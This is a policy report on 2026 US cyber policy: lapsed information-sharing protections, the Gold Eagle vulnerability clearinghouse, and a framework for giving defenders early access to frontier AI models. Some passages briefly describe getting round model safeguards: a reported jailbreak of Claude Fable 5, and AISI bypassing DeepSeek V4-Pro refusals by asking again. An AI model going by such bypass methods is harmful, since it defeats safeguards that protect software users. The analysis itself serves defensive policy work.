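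It is hard to tell how much sharing stopped during the six-week lapse in 2025. Experts had warned that sharing would stop. Some companies said they would continue and others would not say, according to the think tank FDD (2026). The Record's *Extension of CISA 2015 info-sharing protections passes* says the lapse left federal officials "in the dark" about the full scope of threats to critical infrastructure, but it gives no figures. After the first short extension, Cybersecurity Dive reported that companies that had stopped sharing might not want to resume with another expiry date so close.

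A longer renewal has wide support but has stalled in the Senate. The House included a ten-year extension in its version of the 2027 defense policy bill, which passed 216 to 212. The Senate's draft did not include one. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, has vowed to block any renewal that does not also bar CISA from working against online disinformation.

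Geller's *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (2026) reports that about three dozen business groups asked Congress in early November to extend the law for another ten years. On 12 November, with about four weeks left before the existing legal protection expired, the White House task force discussed how to get operators to disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) described this as a discussion of possible approaches, with no new rule or legal protection.

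### The end of CIPAC

The 2015 law helps when one organization sends technical information to another, but less when several companies meet with officials to discuss their weaknesses. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), a framework dating from 2006, protected those joint discussions, according to FDD. DHS disbanded it in March 2025, four months before the White House published the plan.

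Suppose three water companies and the maker of their control software want to tell CISA about a weakness they all share. The 2015 law would cover the technical details of the weakness. But the companies might also want to discuss which towns would lose water first and how long repairs would take, and without CIPAC, their lawyers may tell them not to.

DHS has planned a replacement for CIPAC called the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience, or ANCHOR (Jamison, 2026, *White House, CISA Preview Cyber Strategy, CIRCIA Update & AI Security Initiatives*). Andersen said in February that CIPAC had never focused explicitly on cybersecurity and had left some operators without a clear place. ANCHOR would allow working groups on narrower subjects, such as undersea cables or industrial control systems.

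ANCHOR might not keep CIPAC's legal protections, however. CyberScoop's sources said officials were still considering liability and how open the meetings should be, and FDD reported that companies had received no confirmation on the protections. Without the protections, companies would have less reason to speak freely at meetings.

### The plan's other seven actions

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) audited the whole plan as of 27 August 2026. It counted 103 recommendations and found that the administration had completed a public output for 7, partly implemented 54 and was working on 9. It could not verify the other 33 from public evidence. It found the administration's record strongest where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document. It gave no separate figures for the cyber actions.

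In the table, "unknown" means that public evidence does not settle the matter. The agency may have done the work without announcing it.

| Action | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DHS guidance for companies on AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats | Partly done | Principles for AI in industrial control systems (December 2025) and guidance for AI developers (October 2026) |
| Sharing of known AI vulnerabilities by federal agencies | Unknown | A voluntary process existed before the plan |
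| Defense Department AI frameworks, roadmaps and toolkits | Unknown | No document that settles it |
| Intelligence-community standard on AI assurance | Unknown | No document that settles it |
| AI in the standards, practices and equipment of incident response teams | Partly done | NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile (December 2025) |
| AI in CISA's incident and vulnerability playbooks | Unknown | No document that settles it |
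| Encouraging responsible sharing of AI vulnerability information | Unknown | Task force discussions in November 2026 |

The two guidance documents are for different readers. In December 2025, CISA, Australia's cyber agency and other partners published principles for operators that connect AI to the systems controlling physical equipment. These principles are fairly close to what the White House asked for. The October 2026 guidance, from agencies led by CISA and the NSA, tells developers of frontier models how to strengthen their sandboxes, the closed environments in which they test models. It is voluntary. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) called it the government's most detailed guidance on the subject. It may help prevent another incident like the Hugging Face break-in, but it is of little use to a water company with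 a flawed AI product.

NIST's draft applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI for defense, and attacks that use AI, so it is broader than most of the plan's cyber actions. NIST had begun the work before the plan came out. The framework could shape how response teams prepare, but it is not evidence that any team has added AI tools to its fly-away kit.

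Gold Eagle was set up for ordinary software flaws, so it does not fulfill the two actions on sharing AI vulnerabilities. The task force may come closer to doing so. At its November meeting, Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology lead and a vice chair of the task force, described progress on national standards for AI developers. EconoTimes reported that the standards would cover reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information, but were still under discussion.

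A separate CISA directive, which could also be confused with the playbooks, has changed how civilian agencies deal with vulnerabilities. According to Wiley Rein, it encourages them to fix flaws based on risk and how easily attackers can exploit them.

The two national security items are the hardest for outsiders to check, since the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies can keep such documents internal. Congress has also given the Defense Department new instructions on AI in a defense policy act, which WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes as pushing for rapid adoption but, unlike the plan, adding some restraints. The department may have revised its frameworks in response, but the act does not prove it.

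Progress is more visible on some of the plan's other cyber items. NIST has issued a first draft on threats to the computing environments of AI data centers, and the president told agencies in a memorandum to draw up a roadmap for high-security computing. Besides assessing Kimi K3 jointly with AISI, CAISI has evaluated two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The Wilson Center took these assessments as evidence of a working evaluation program, but found that the public record did not yet show how agencies use the results in decisions about critical infrastructure.

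## How does Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for software flaws, work?

Gold Eagle takes in reports of software flaws that people have found with AI, checks them, and tries to get the serious ones fixed first. The Treasury Department leads it, and much of the work happens on a reporting platform at Carnegie Mellon University. The administration launched it on 14 July 2026 but has only partly explained how it works and does not appear to have published any results. Taking part is voluntary, and Gold Eagle cannot make anyone install a patch.

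### The order behind it

Gold Eagle comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Every task in Section 2 of the order has a deadline, unlike the cyber actions in the AI Action Plan, which had none. Most of the tasks were due after 30 days, on 2 July.

Some of the tasks are vague. The Defense Department and the committee that sets security policy for national security systems had to "prioritize" cyber defense by taking "appropriate and expeditious action", which could mean almost anything. Two short clauses deal with grants and hiring.

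The order required CISA to issue binding operational directives, which civilian federal agencies must follow, and other guidance. These had to speed up the defense of civilian agencies' systems and create or expand federal programs for AI-enabled defensive tools. They also had to help state and local governments and infrastructure operators, such as "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities," get security tools. Where appropriate, those tools could include covered frontier models, the AI models that the NSA judges to exceed a threshold of cyber capability. This help for operators fills a gap in the AI Action Plan, which praised AI as a defensive tool but did not ask any agency to get it to small hospitals.

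The order required the Treasury to form the clearinghouse in consultation with CISA, the NSA and the National Cyber Director, and in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and infrastructure operators. It gives the clearinghouse three jobs: coordinating searches for flaws to avoid duplicate work, finding and confirming flaws, and coordinating repairs and the distribution of patches. The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle 12 days after the deadline, but said the clearinghouse had already begun to take in reports. It also said Gold Eagle uses the government's "existing authorities and resources", so the launch brought no new powers over software makers.

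### What CISA has issued

CISA (2026) released Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June, eight days after the order. It merges and updates two older directives. Civilian agencies now decide which flaws to patch first based on whether the affected machine faces the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack would give them. When all four factors indicate high risk, an agency has three days to fix the flaw, according to *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026). Agencies can put off lower-risk fixes.

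Three days is much shorter than the 43-day average in Verizon's data. In some cases agencies must also check whether an intruder got in before they applied the patch, which is sensible because exploitation now often starts before patching. Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to meet the new deadlines, so it is too early to judge whether they comply.

In the fall, CISA was already giving federal agencies deadlines of a few days to fix flaws. On Tuesday, 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* on flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. The flaws could let hackers take control of government web servers without a password.

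None of this binds hospitals. Inside Privacy reported that Nick Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, said the agency "strongly encourages all partners to adopt similar actions". A hospital that lacks the staff to patch in 43 days will not be able to patch in three just because CISA encourages it.

CISA has made less visible progress in providing tools. Andersen said on 3 June that the agency would give its federal partners access to certain AI platforms within days, according to AFCEA's *CISA To Roll Out Several Initiatives in the Coming Days* (2026). It is unclear whether they received it, and the promise did not cover rural hospitals or local utilities.

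On 16 July the NSA (2026) published guidance with CISA and agencies in Japan and the Netherlands on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of telling a developer about a flaw before making it public. In September CISA stopped publishing its weekly lists of new vulnerabilities. According to Geller (2026), it wants to help companies pick out the important flaws instead.

### From a finding to a confirmed flaw

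Suppose a bank uses an AI model to check an open-source program that makes document previews, and the model finds a flaw. Two volunteers maintain the program. A small hospital's document server contains a copy of it, but nobody at the hospital knows that.

In principle, Gold Eagle gets involved before the bank starts looking for flaws. A senior White House official said the clearinghouse would keep people from wasting resources on "fixing or scanning for the same vulnerabilities", according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. So it might warn the bank that someone else is already searching the preview program. Gold Eagle will also look for flaws itself, using closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos, an official said in CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. The government has not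 explained how it divides up the searching. After the launch, the law firm Paul Hastings noted that nobody outside knew which companies were taking part.

Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on handling vulnerabilities and advises organizations on the subject as head of Luta Security, doubts that this coordination will achieve much. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like, and that a more realistic gain would be to stop government agencies from duplicating each other's scans.

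Next, the bank has to report the flaw. The main platform for this is the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a website where the finder of a flaw, the software's maker and a coordinator can discuss it privately. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) developed VINCE and uses it for its own disclosure work, according to its *Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE)*. CERT/CC is part of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research organization. CISA was using VINCE before Gold Eagle existed, although some coverage of the launch called it new. Idaho National Laboratory, which helps CISA with disclosure, already described VINCE as the preferred portal in May, in *Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026).

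Official accounts differ on where to report a flaw. CISA wants AI-enabled reports to go to Gold Eagle and "traditional" ones to VINCE, according to its fact sheet of 14 August. According to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026), Gold Eagle sorts reports first, and those that qualify for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE. But Paul Ruggiero of SEI told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE itself would take in "AI-scale vulnerability reporting". The simplest explanation is that the name has two meanings. The White House uses "Gold Eagle" for the whole partnership of agencies and companies, while CISA uses it for software that works with VINCE. It is unclear what makes a report "AI-enabled", now that most researchers use AI for at least part of their work.

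Someone must then confirm that the flaw is real, usually by reproducing it. CISA says its software supports this, and Ruggiero said that VINCE would use automation and AI to analyze and rank reports before they reach CERT/CC. The government has not published how often the software errs or when a person checks its work. Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that validation is still largely human work, even at Anthropic. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, considers that worry "probably a bit outdated". Cybersecurity Dive reports that organizations have become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense.

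Gold Eagle also has to remove duplicate reports, which matter more now because many people use similar models to search the same popular code. Bean's slides show that in CISA's ordinary process, an analyst compares a new report with the public catalog of known flaws and with old cases before opening a new case. Gold Eagle automates some of this, but it can only compare reports it has. If a researcher in Brazil has already emailed the two volunteers about the same flaw, Gold Eagle may not have that report, and the volunteers will hear about the flaw twice.

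### From a confirmed flaw to a patched server

By this point Gold Eagle may hold thousands of confirmed flaws, too many to fix at once. A team of engineers from industry and government ranks them and helps with the fixes, the White House official said at the launch. The team has to decide, for example, whether to fix the flaw in the preview program before one in a water pump's controller. The administration has not said how many engineers there are or who employs them, and it has not published the team's criteria.

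The four tests in Directive 26-04 are an obvious starting point, but they were written for agencies that know their own machines. Moussouris argues that two or three of the four depend on the organization, so a central body cannot give a hospital, a bank and a federal agency a single ranking that is right for all of them. The hospital's server might face the internet while the bank's sits behind several layers of protection. Gold Eagle can still add information that the hospital and the bank lack, because the government knows which industries foreign spies and criminal gangs are currently targeting and could use that to move a flaw up the list.

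The volunteers then need to hear about the flaw. In CISA's usual, well-documented process, an analyst connects them with the finder through VINCE and helps the two sides talk. But a government might prefer to keep a flaw secret for a while so that its spies can use it, and one of Gold Eagle's partners is the NSA, an intelligence agency. The United States has a procedure for such cases, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies weigh whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret.

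*When AI Finds a Software Flaw, Who Decides* (Schlangen, 2026) points out that neither the executive order nor CISA's fact sheet sets out who may delay telling a software maker about a flaw. Schlangen wants Congress to require Gold Eagle to record where each finding came from and, by default, tell the maker at once. An agency that wanted a delay would have to take the case to the Equities Process. There is no public evidence that Gold Eagle has withheld a flaw, but the rule would still be worth having, because a company has a reason not to report a flaw if it suspects the flaw may be used as a weapon. Delay is also riskier than it used to be, because if a company's model found the flaw, a criminal's model can probably find it too.

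Even if the volunteers get the report, they may be busy or may not answer. Gold Eagle cannot compel them, and a coordinator's main form of pressure is publicity. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* observes that hard-to-reach vendors often become easier to reach after someone publishes a flaw or two without them. This works better on a company that could lose customers than on two volunteers with day jobs. An engineer from the clearinghouse who wrote the patch would help them far more. A White House official promised to do "everything we can" for open-source maintainers, but did not announce specific help.

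Most findings stall at the patching stage. Moussouris cited Anthropic's public tracker of the flaws it has reported to developers, which showed that only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid flaws, or about 6%, had been patched. Moussouris noted that Anthropic had not kept the tracker up to date, so the true number may have been higher. Still, the figures suggest that a clearinghouse could double the number of confirmed flaws without making much software safer.

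Finally, the patch has to reach the hospital. At the launch, Gold Eagle's administrators were still building a system to share vulnerability information without leaks. By September, Gold Eagle's functions included sending validated information to software makers, system operators and federal agencies, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. How a rural hospital would receive this information is not documented. The hospital might get an alert from CISA, a warning from the healthcare ISAC, or an update from the company that sold it the document server.

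A public patch also helps attackers, so defenders would gain most from a warning that arrives before the patch, perhaps with advice to switch off document previews for a week. But each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. A warning sent only to large banks and cloud companies would be fairly safe but would miss the organizations that need it most. The administration has not said how widely it will share such warnings.

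The hospital decides for itself when to act on whatever it receives. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) described Gold Eagle as mainly a way to coordinate, with no authority to order companies to fix flaws. A civilian federal agency with the same document server would have to meet CISA's deadline, but the hospital does not. Gold Eagle does not supply an engineer to install the patch, and the hospital still has to find a quiet night to take the server down.

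### Does the country need it?

Stamos, the security chief who told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was already coordinating well, also objects to where the administration put the clearinghouse. Congress had given CISA the job of raising awareness of vulnerabilities, but the administration then shrank the agency, ended an important collaboration forum and froze many of its partnerships with operators. Stamos sees "no reason to recreate any of this" elsewhere. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at DHS, also asked why the government did not put more resources into existing structures.

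CISA replied in its August fact sheet that it helps run Gold Eagle. The agency also said that Gold Eagle supplements rather than replaces the work of companies and volunteers, and that the volume of AI-found flaws calls for new tools around VINCE, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*. This answers the charge that the administration cut CISA out, but it does not show that a new body under the Treasury works better than a larger CISA would have.

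The best argument for some kind of national coordinator is that a few flaws are too widespread for any one company to handle. In 2021 hackers exploited Log4j, an open-source logging tool built into many commercial products, often without any record. CISA, companies and others spent months finding and fixing the affected software, according to CyberScoop. The bank's flaw in the preview program is a small version of the same problem. Lorenc sees Gold Eagle as "a place you go when you know something needs national coordination," and does not expect people to report there first.

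Lorenc also values the simpler service of telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it. Cybersecurity Dive found that experts supported raising awareness of new patches more than any other possible role for the clearinghouse. Gold Eagle could also publicize patches that users write for old versions of programs that the developers no longer support, and suggest other ways to reduce the risk for industrial equipment that owners can't patch. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, thinks sharing this information would help local governments and other small operators most, because they can't find the flaws themselves.

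### Can it cope, and is it safe?

Moussouris, who takes a middle position, told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse to confirm findings, remove duplicates and send fixes to everyone affected would bring "real value if it is executed well", but CERT/CC cannot afford enough analysts to run a program of this size. Reports could wait for weeks or even months, which for the bank's flaw would be worse than emailing the volunteers directly.

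SEI's answer is the automation that Ruggiero described. It should help with sorting, which is repetitive, but will probably help less when an analyst has to persuade a reluctant company that its product is broken. CISA has recommended that organizations also automate their own ranking of flaws. In August, Andersen called for "ruthless prioritization", effectively admitting that many flaws will go unfixed.

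Securing VINCE is a harder problem, because it will hold a growing collection of serious unpatched flaws that criminals and foreign governments will want to steal. Moussouris asked why anyone would break into more than a thousand software projects and companies when they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". Moussouris also noted that CISA had recently left keys to its Amazon cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months.

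The White House official's remark about distributing vulnerabilities without leaks shows that the administration knows about the danger. It has not described the protections, and could reasonably keep some of them secret. It could reduce the risk by storing less information, for example by deleting technical details once a patch is out.

Companies also have reasons not to report flaws. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief now at Keeper Security, told GovCIO Media & Research that there was little detail about legal protections for companies that report flaws, and that companies may be especially hesitant when no fix exists yet. Gold Eagle most needs reports of those unfixed flaws. The 2015 information-sharing law may cover such reports, as long as Congress keeps renewing it.

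The choice of the Treasury adds to the trust problem. Researchers and software makers have dealt with CERT/CC for decades and know CISA, and Moussouris said that the Treasury "has neither the coordination mission nor those relationships." The choice does have some logic, since large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. It may not matter much if the Treasury only chairs the meetings while CISA and CERT/CC handle the reports, but the government has not made clear who runs the clearinghouse from day to day.

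### Lightwell, Akrites and Athena

Three industry projects that overlap with Gold Eagle started at around the same time. According to Moussouris, Akrites coordinates disclosure, Athena orchestrates findings, and Lightwell sells the fix.

| Project | Who runs it | Main role | Closest part of Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrites | Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software | Coordinating the disclosure of flaws | Contact with maintainers |
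| Athena | Chainguard | Organizing findings | Intake and sorting |
| Lightwell | IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat | Selling fixes | Repair and distribution |

The bank could take its finding to one of these instead of to the government. For an open-source program, Akrites might well be the better choice, because the Linux Foundation already works with the people who write open-source software. None of the three has the government's knowledge of foreign hackers. A commercial service that sells fixes will look after paying customers first, and the small hospital may not be one.

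With so many bodies involved, the volunteers could receive reports of the same flaw from several of them, the problem Gold Eagle was supposed to solve. Lorenc, whose company runs Athena, said the industry coordinators hoped to work harmoniously with the government and each other, and predicted "some flowchart about who you tell in what order", but the government has not published one.

### No results yet

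The administration does not appear to have released any figures for Gold Eagle by early December 2026, nearly five months after the launch, such as how many reports have come in, how many proved real, or how many led to a patch. At the launch, an official described a "step function change" in the scale of discovery, but this referred to the number of flaws AI finds, not to the clearinghouse's performance.

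Some silence is understandable, because naming an unpatched flaw would help attackers and the first months of any program are messy. But Gold Eagle could publish totals without helping attackers. It could also describe a single flaw it helped to fix, once most users had installed the patch.

Moussouris urged the government in July to measure how many flaws get fixed, how long a patch takes and how often the same bugs return, before and after the program began. Without the earlier figures, the Treasury could report next year that it had processed 10,000 flaws, but nobody would know whether hospitals were patching any sooner.

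## Can governments get the strongest AI models to defenders first?

Governments can get a strong model to some defenders first, as the United States did for about two weeks in the summer of 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Executive Order 14409, which also created Gold Eagle, set up a voluntary process that gives the government and selected partners early access to the AI models best at hacking. The administration has kept the rules and the list of partners secret. It is less clear whether early access helps a small hospital. Even a 30-day head start is shorter than the average organization takes to install one patch, so most of the benefit would have to come through software makers.

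### How a head start would work

Suppose a new AI model can find software flaws that no earlier model could. If everyone gets it on the same day, the company that makes a hospital's document server and a criminal gang can start searching that software for flaws at the same time. Getting the model a month earlier would give the company an advantage, because it could fix the flaws it finds and publish patches before the gang starts searching.

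Defenders' advantage ends when attackers can use an equally good model. They might steal access to the defenders' model, get around its safeguards once it is on sale, or wait for an open-weight model to catch up.

### What Section 3 of the order says

The order gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. One reason to keep the tests secret is that a developer who knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold.

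By the same date, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. The developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that would get the model early. The stated aims of this early access are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

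Only the government gets the 30 days of early access. According to the text in the Federal Register, this period comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", and the order does not set how long those partners have it before the public does. During the government's 30 days, the hospital would benefit only if an agency used the model to look for flaws and reported them to the software's maker.

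Section 3 ends by saying that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

### June 2026

Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's newest models. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for everyone to be sure of complying. It had ninety minutes to do so, according to the nonprofit Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the framework's records. The department had never before used this power to control access to an AI model.

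The government did not publish the directive, so most of what outsiders know about its reasons comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The technique it reviewed was to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company had a commercial reason to play the matter down. Still, a defender would make the same request, so a safeguard that refused it would also refuse the maker of the hospital's document server.

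A limited set of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 first. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026). Defenders who had built the models into their work lost access to them for those 19 days, along with everyone else.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a preview for a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch around 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

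### Is this licensing in practice?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the steps together amount to a license, though no single one does. The Commerce Department had just shown what it could do to a developer, so OpenAI had good reason to agree when officials asked it two weeks later to hold back a model. The think tank also warns that a president could use an unpublished process to favor one company over another, or to give one political party early access and deny it to the other.

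The administration can correctly say that the order rules out licensing. The law firm Sidley Austin reads the order the same way in *Cyber Strategy at the AI Frontier*, but adds that its voluntary nature "should not obscure its practical importance". By early July, OpenAI was waiting for the government's approval to release a product, which is most of what people mean by a license.

Many critics accept that the government should sometimes be able to stop a release. The Center for American Progress says the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear and fair procedures. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) calls a security review before release reasonable in principle, but wants a time limit, after which the developer may release the model. In the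 GPT-5.6 case, there was no public rule for when the review period started, what could extend it or what happened when it ended.

### The unpublished framework

The seven-page framework is dated 31 July. White House staff went over it with leading AI companies on 4 August, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details.

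The press has reported some of the framework's contents. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), it covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said that it clearly defines neither condition. Developers are supposed to submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies review them. Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, so it does nothing to slow the models that are likely to end defenders' head start. The United States could not make a Chinese company hand over a model early in any case.

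Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to see the framework, the list of partners and the legal basis for the program. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the government's letter of 30 October and its index of the withheld records. The government said that releasing material it withheld on national security grounds could cause "grave damage". In August, a White House official had told reporters that the administration would not necessarily broadcast things "just because things are unclassified". The national security exemption the government now cites is for classified material, so officials may have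 classified the framework since then. The government pointed to a draft of an executive order on AI security as the program's legal authority.

The government could publish more without helping attackers. De Mooy notes that export rules for encryption have long given public thresholds, such as key length in bits, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. The NSA could similarly say what kinds of hacking ability qualify a model as covered without releasing the test questions.

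Gizmodo reported that officials also told CAISI in June to pause public reports on its model reviews. Any pause was either partial or short, because CAISI and AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 in July.

### Who has received early access?

About 100 organizations had access by early August, according to De Mooy, but the government had not published any criteria for choosing them. The index that Bot Mutiny summarized lists 28 emails and letters to AI developers, dated 25 June to 17 September, that identify partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The government withheld these messages partly because the partners came from confidential customer lists.

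This suggests that an organization's best route to early access is to already be a customer of an AI developer. Large banks and software makers usually are, but a rural hospital may well not be. CISA is supposed to help small operators get covered frontier models where appropriate. It is unclear whether any of them, or CISA itself, has received one, and the government is withholding records that might answer the question.

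A list of 100 could not include many small operators in a country with thousands of hospitals and tens of thousands of water systems. These operators would mostly benefit indirectly, when a partner fixed software they use. AI companies also run their own programs for defenders, including Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

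Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated on 16 October 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. If that gap holds, an open model as good at hacking as GPT-5.6 would appear in about January or February 2027. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the strongest open model on its cyber index.

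British tests found similar gaps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared an earlier version, GLM-5.2, with closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treated the second result as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

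Open models are also cheap to misuse. AISI estimated that a long run on a cyber range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for closed models that performed as well or better. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, AISI got around the refusal by asking again a few times.

### Is 30 days long enough?

Suppose the maker of the hospital's document server receives a new model on day 0, and the model goes on sale to the public on day 30. The maker uses it to find a serious flaw and publishes a patch on day 15, which is an optimistic guess. A federal agency that meets CISA's three-day deadline for the riskiest flaws installs the patch by day 18. An organization that takes 43 days, the average in Verizon's data, installs it on day 58.

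The table compares these dates with the day attackers could exploit the flaw by each of several routes. A month counts as 30 days.

| How attackers catch up | Day | Agency that patches in 3 days | Organization that patches in 43 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| They study the published patch | 15 or soon after | Exposed for up to 3 days | Exposed for up to 43 days |
| They get around the new model's safeguards when it goes on sale | 30 | Safe 12 days earlier | Exposed for 28 days |
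| They use an open model that trails by 4 months | 150 | Safe 132 days earlier | Safe 92 days earlier |
| They use an open model that trails by 6 to 7 months | 210 to 240 | Safe 192 to 222 days earlier | Safe 152 to 182 days earlier |

If attackers had to wait for an open model, even the slow organization would have months to spare. Most of that protection would come from the open-weight lag of six or seven months, and early access would add only one more. If attackers could get around the new model's safeguards as soon as it went on sale, 30 days of early access would not be enough. Even a patch published on day 0 would leave the slow organization exposed for 13 days.

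The first row of the table is the most worrying, because attackers who work from the patch do not need the new model. Epoch AI tested this with Firefox, whose developers publish some security fixes in its public code before the update reaches users. It reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, and that the exploits needed only one click from the victim. An open model that is months behind at finding new flaws may therefore still be able to exploit those that others have found and fixed.

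The head start would still help the hospital, because without it the gang might find the flaw before the software maker did. The hospital would then have no patch to install, however quick its staff were.

Partners got GPT-5.6 about two weeks before the public did. On the same assumptions, the patch would have come out a day after the public release.

### What the head start depends on

The calculation assumes that the right organization has the model. Even two weeks could be valuable to a cloud company, which patches its own machines, or to a browser maker, which can update most users automatically. The maker of the hospital's document server, however, has to wait for the hospital to install the patch.

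Operators could gain more from using the model themselves than the table suggests. Many weaknesses are in an organization's own setup, such as a server exposed to the internet by mistake. The water company can fix such an error without publishing anything, so attackers learn nothing from the fix. AISI's two-week search of its own research platform found problems of this kind. That gain would be a good reason to include a few hundred small operators among the trusted partners, perhaps with an engineer to run the model for them.

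The number of flaws matters as much as the time. The maker can probably fix one serious flaw in the document server within the month, but if the new model finds 400, the maker will have to leave many for later, and the hospital may never install all the patches that are released. Most of the critical vulnerabilities in Verizon's study were never fully fixed, so the 43-day average may understate how long slower organizations take.

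Defenders' head start also depends on how long the safeguards on the public version hold. Anthropic said that testers had not found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, but that somebody probably would eventually. If that takes five months, defenders get most of the head start that the table suggests they gain from the open-weight lag, but if it takes a weekend, they get little more than the pre-release period.

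Giving defenders early access also helps only if attackers lack a comparable model, which is probably truer of criminal gangs than of a foreign intelligence service. Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models had already closed the gap. The measurements from AISI and Epoch AI suggest that this was an overstatement, at least for finding new flaws, but the Firefox result supports a weaker version of the claim.

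### Favored firms and leaks

When a government chooses which companies get early access, it also gives them a commercial advantage. Smaller and open-source AI developers worry that the framework could entrench closed models with the government's approval, Nolan reported, and some critics fear that a handful of large firms are shaping the rules. The Federation of American Scientists notes that agencies choose partners and assess models through internal processes.

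Giving some defenders early access means excluding others, and publishing the list of partners would show hackers whom to target. This justifies keeping some names secret, but not the selection criteria, because a hospital cannot apply for access if it does not know what would qualify it.

Giving more people access also raises the risk of a leak. A partner's employee could sell a login, or an intruder could use the partner's account to look for flaws. The reported framework tries to reduce this risk during the government's review by keeping the model in a high-security environment, logging access in detail and limiting which employees can use it. It is unclear whether similar rules apply to the 100 or so partners. Partners would normally use a closed model through the developer's own systems, where the developer could watch for misuse and cut off an account. A stolen login would therefore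 do less lasting damage than a stolen copy of the model.

Delay also hurts defenders who are not on the list, because they have to wait along with the criminals. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their own models abroad. A hospital that turned to a Chinese open model for its security work would get a weaker tool, but one the US government could not shut off.

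### What allied governments get

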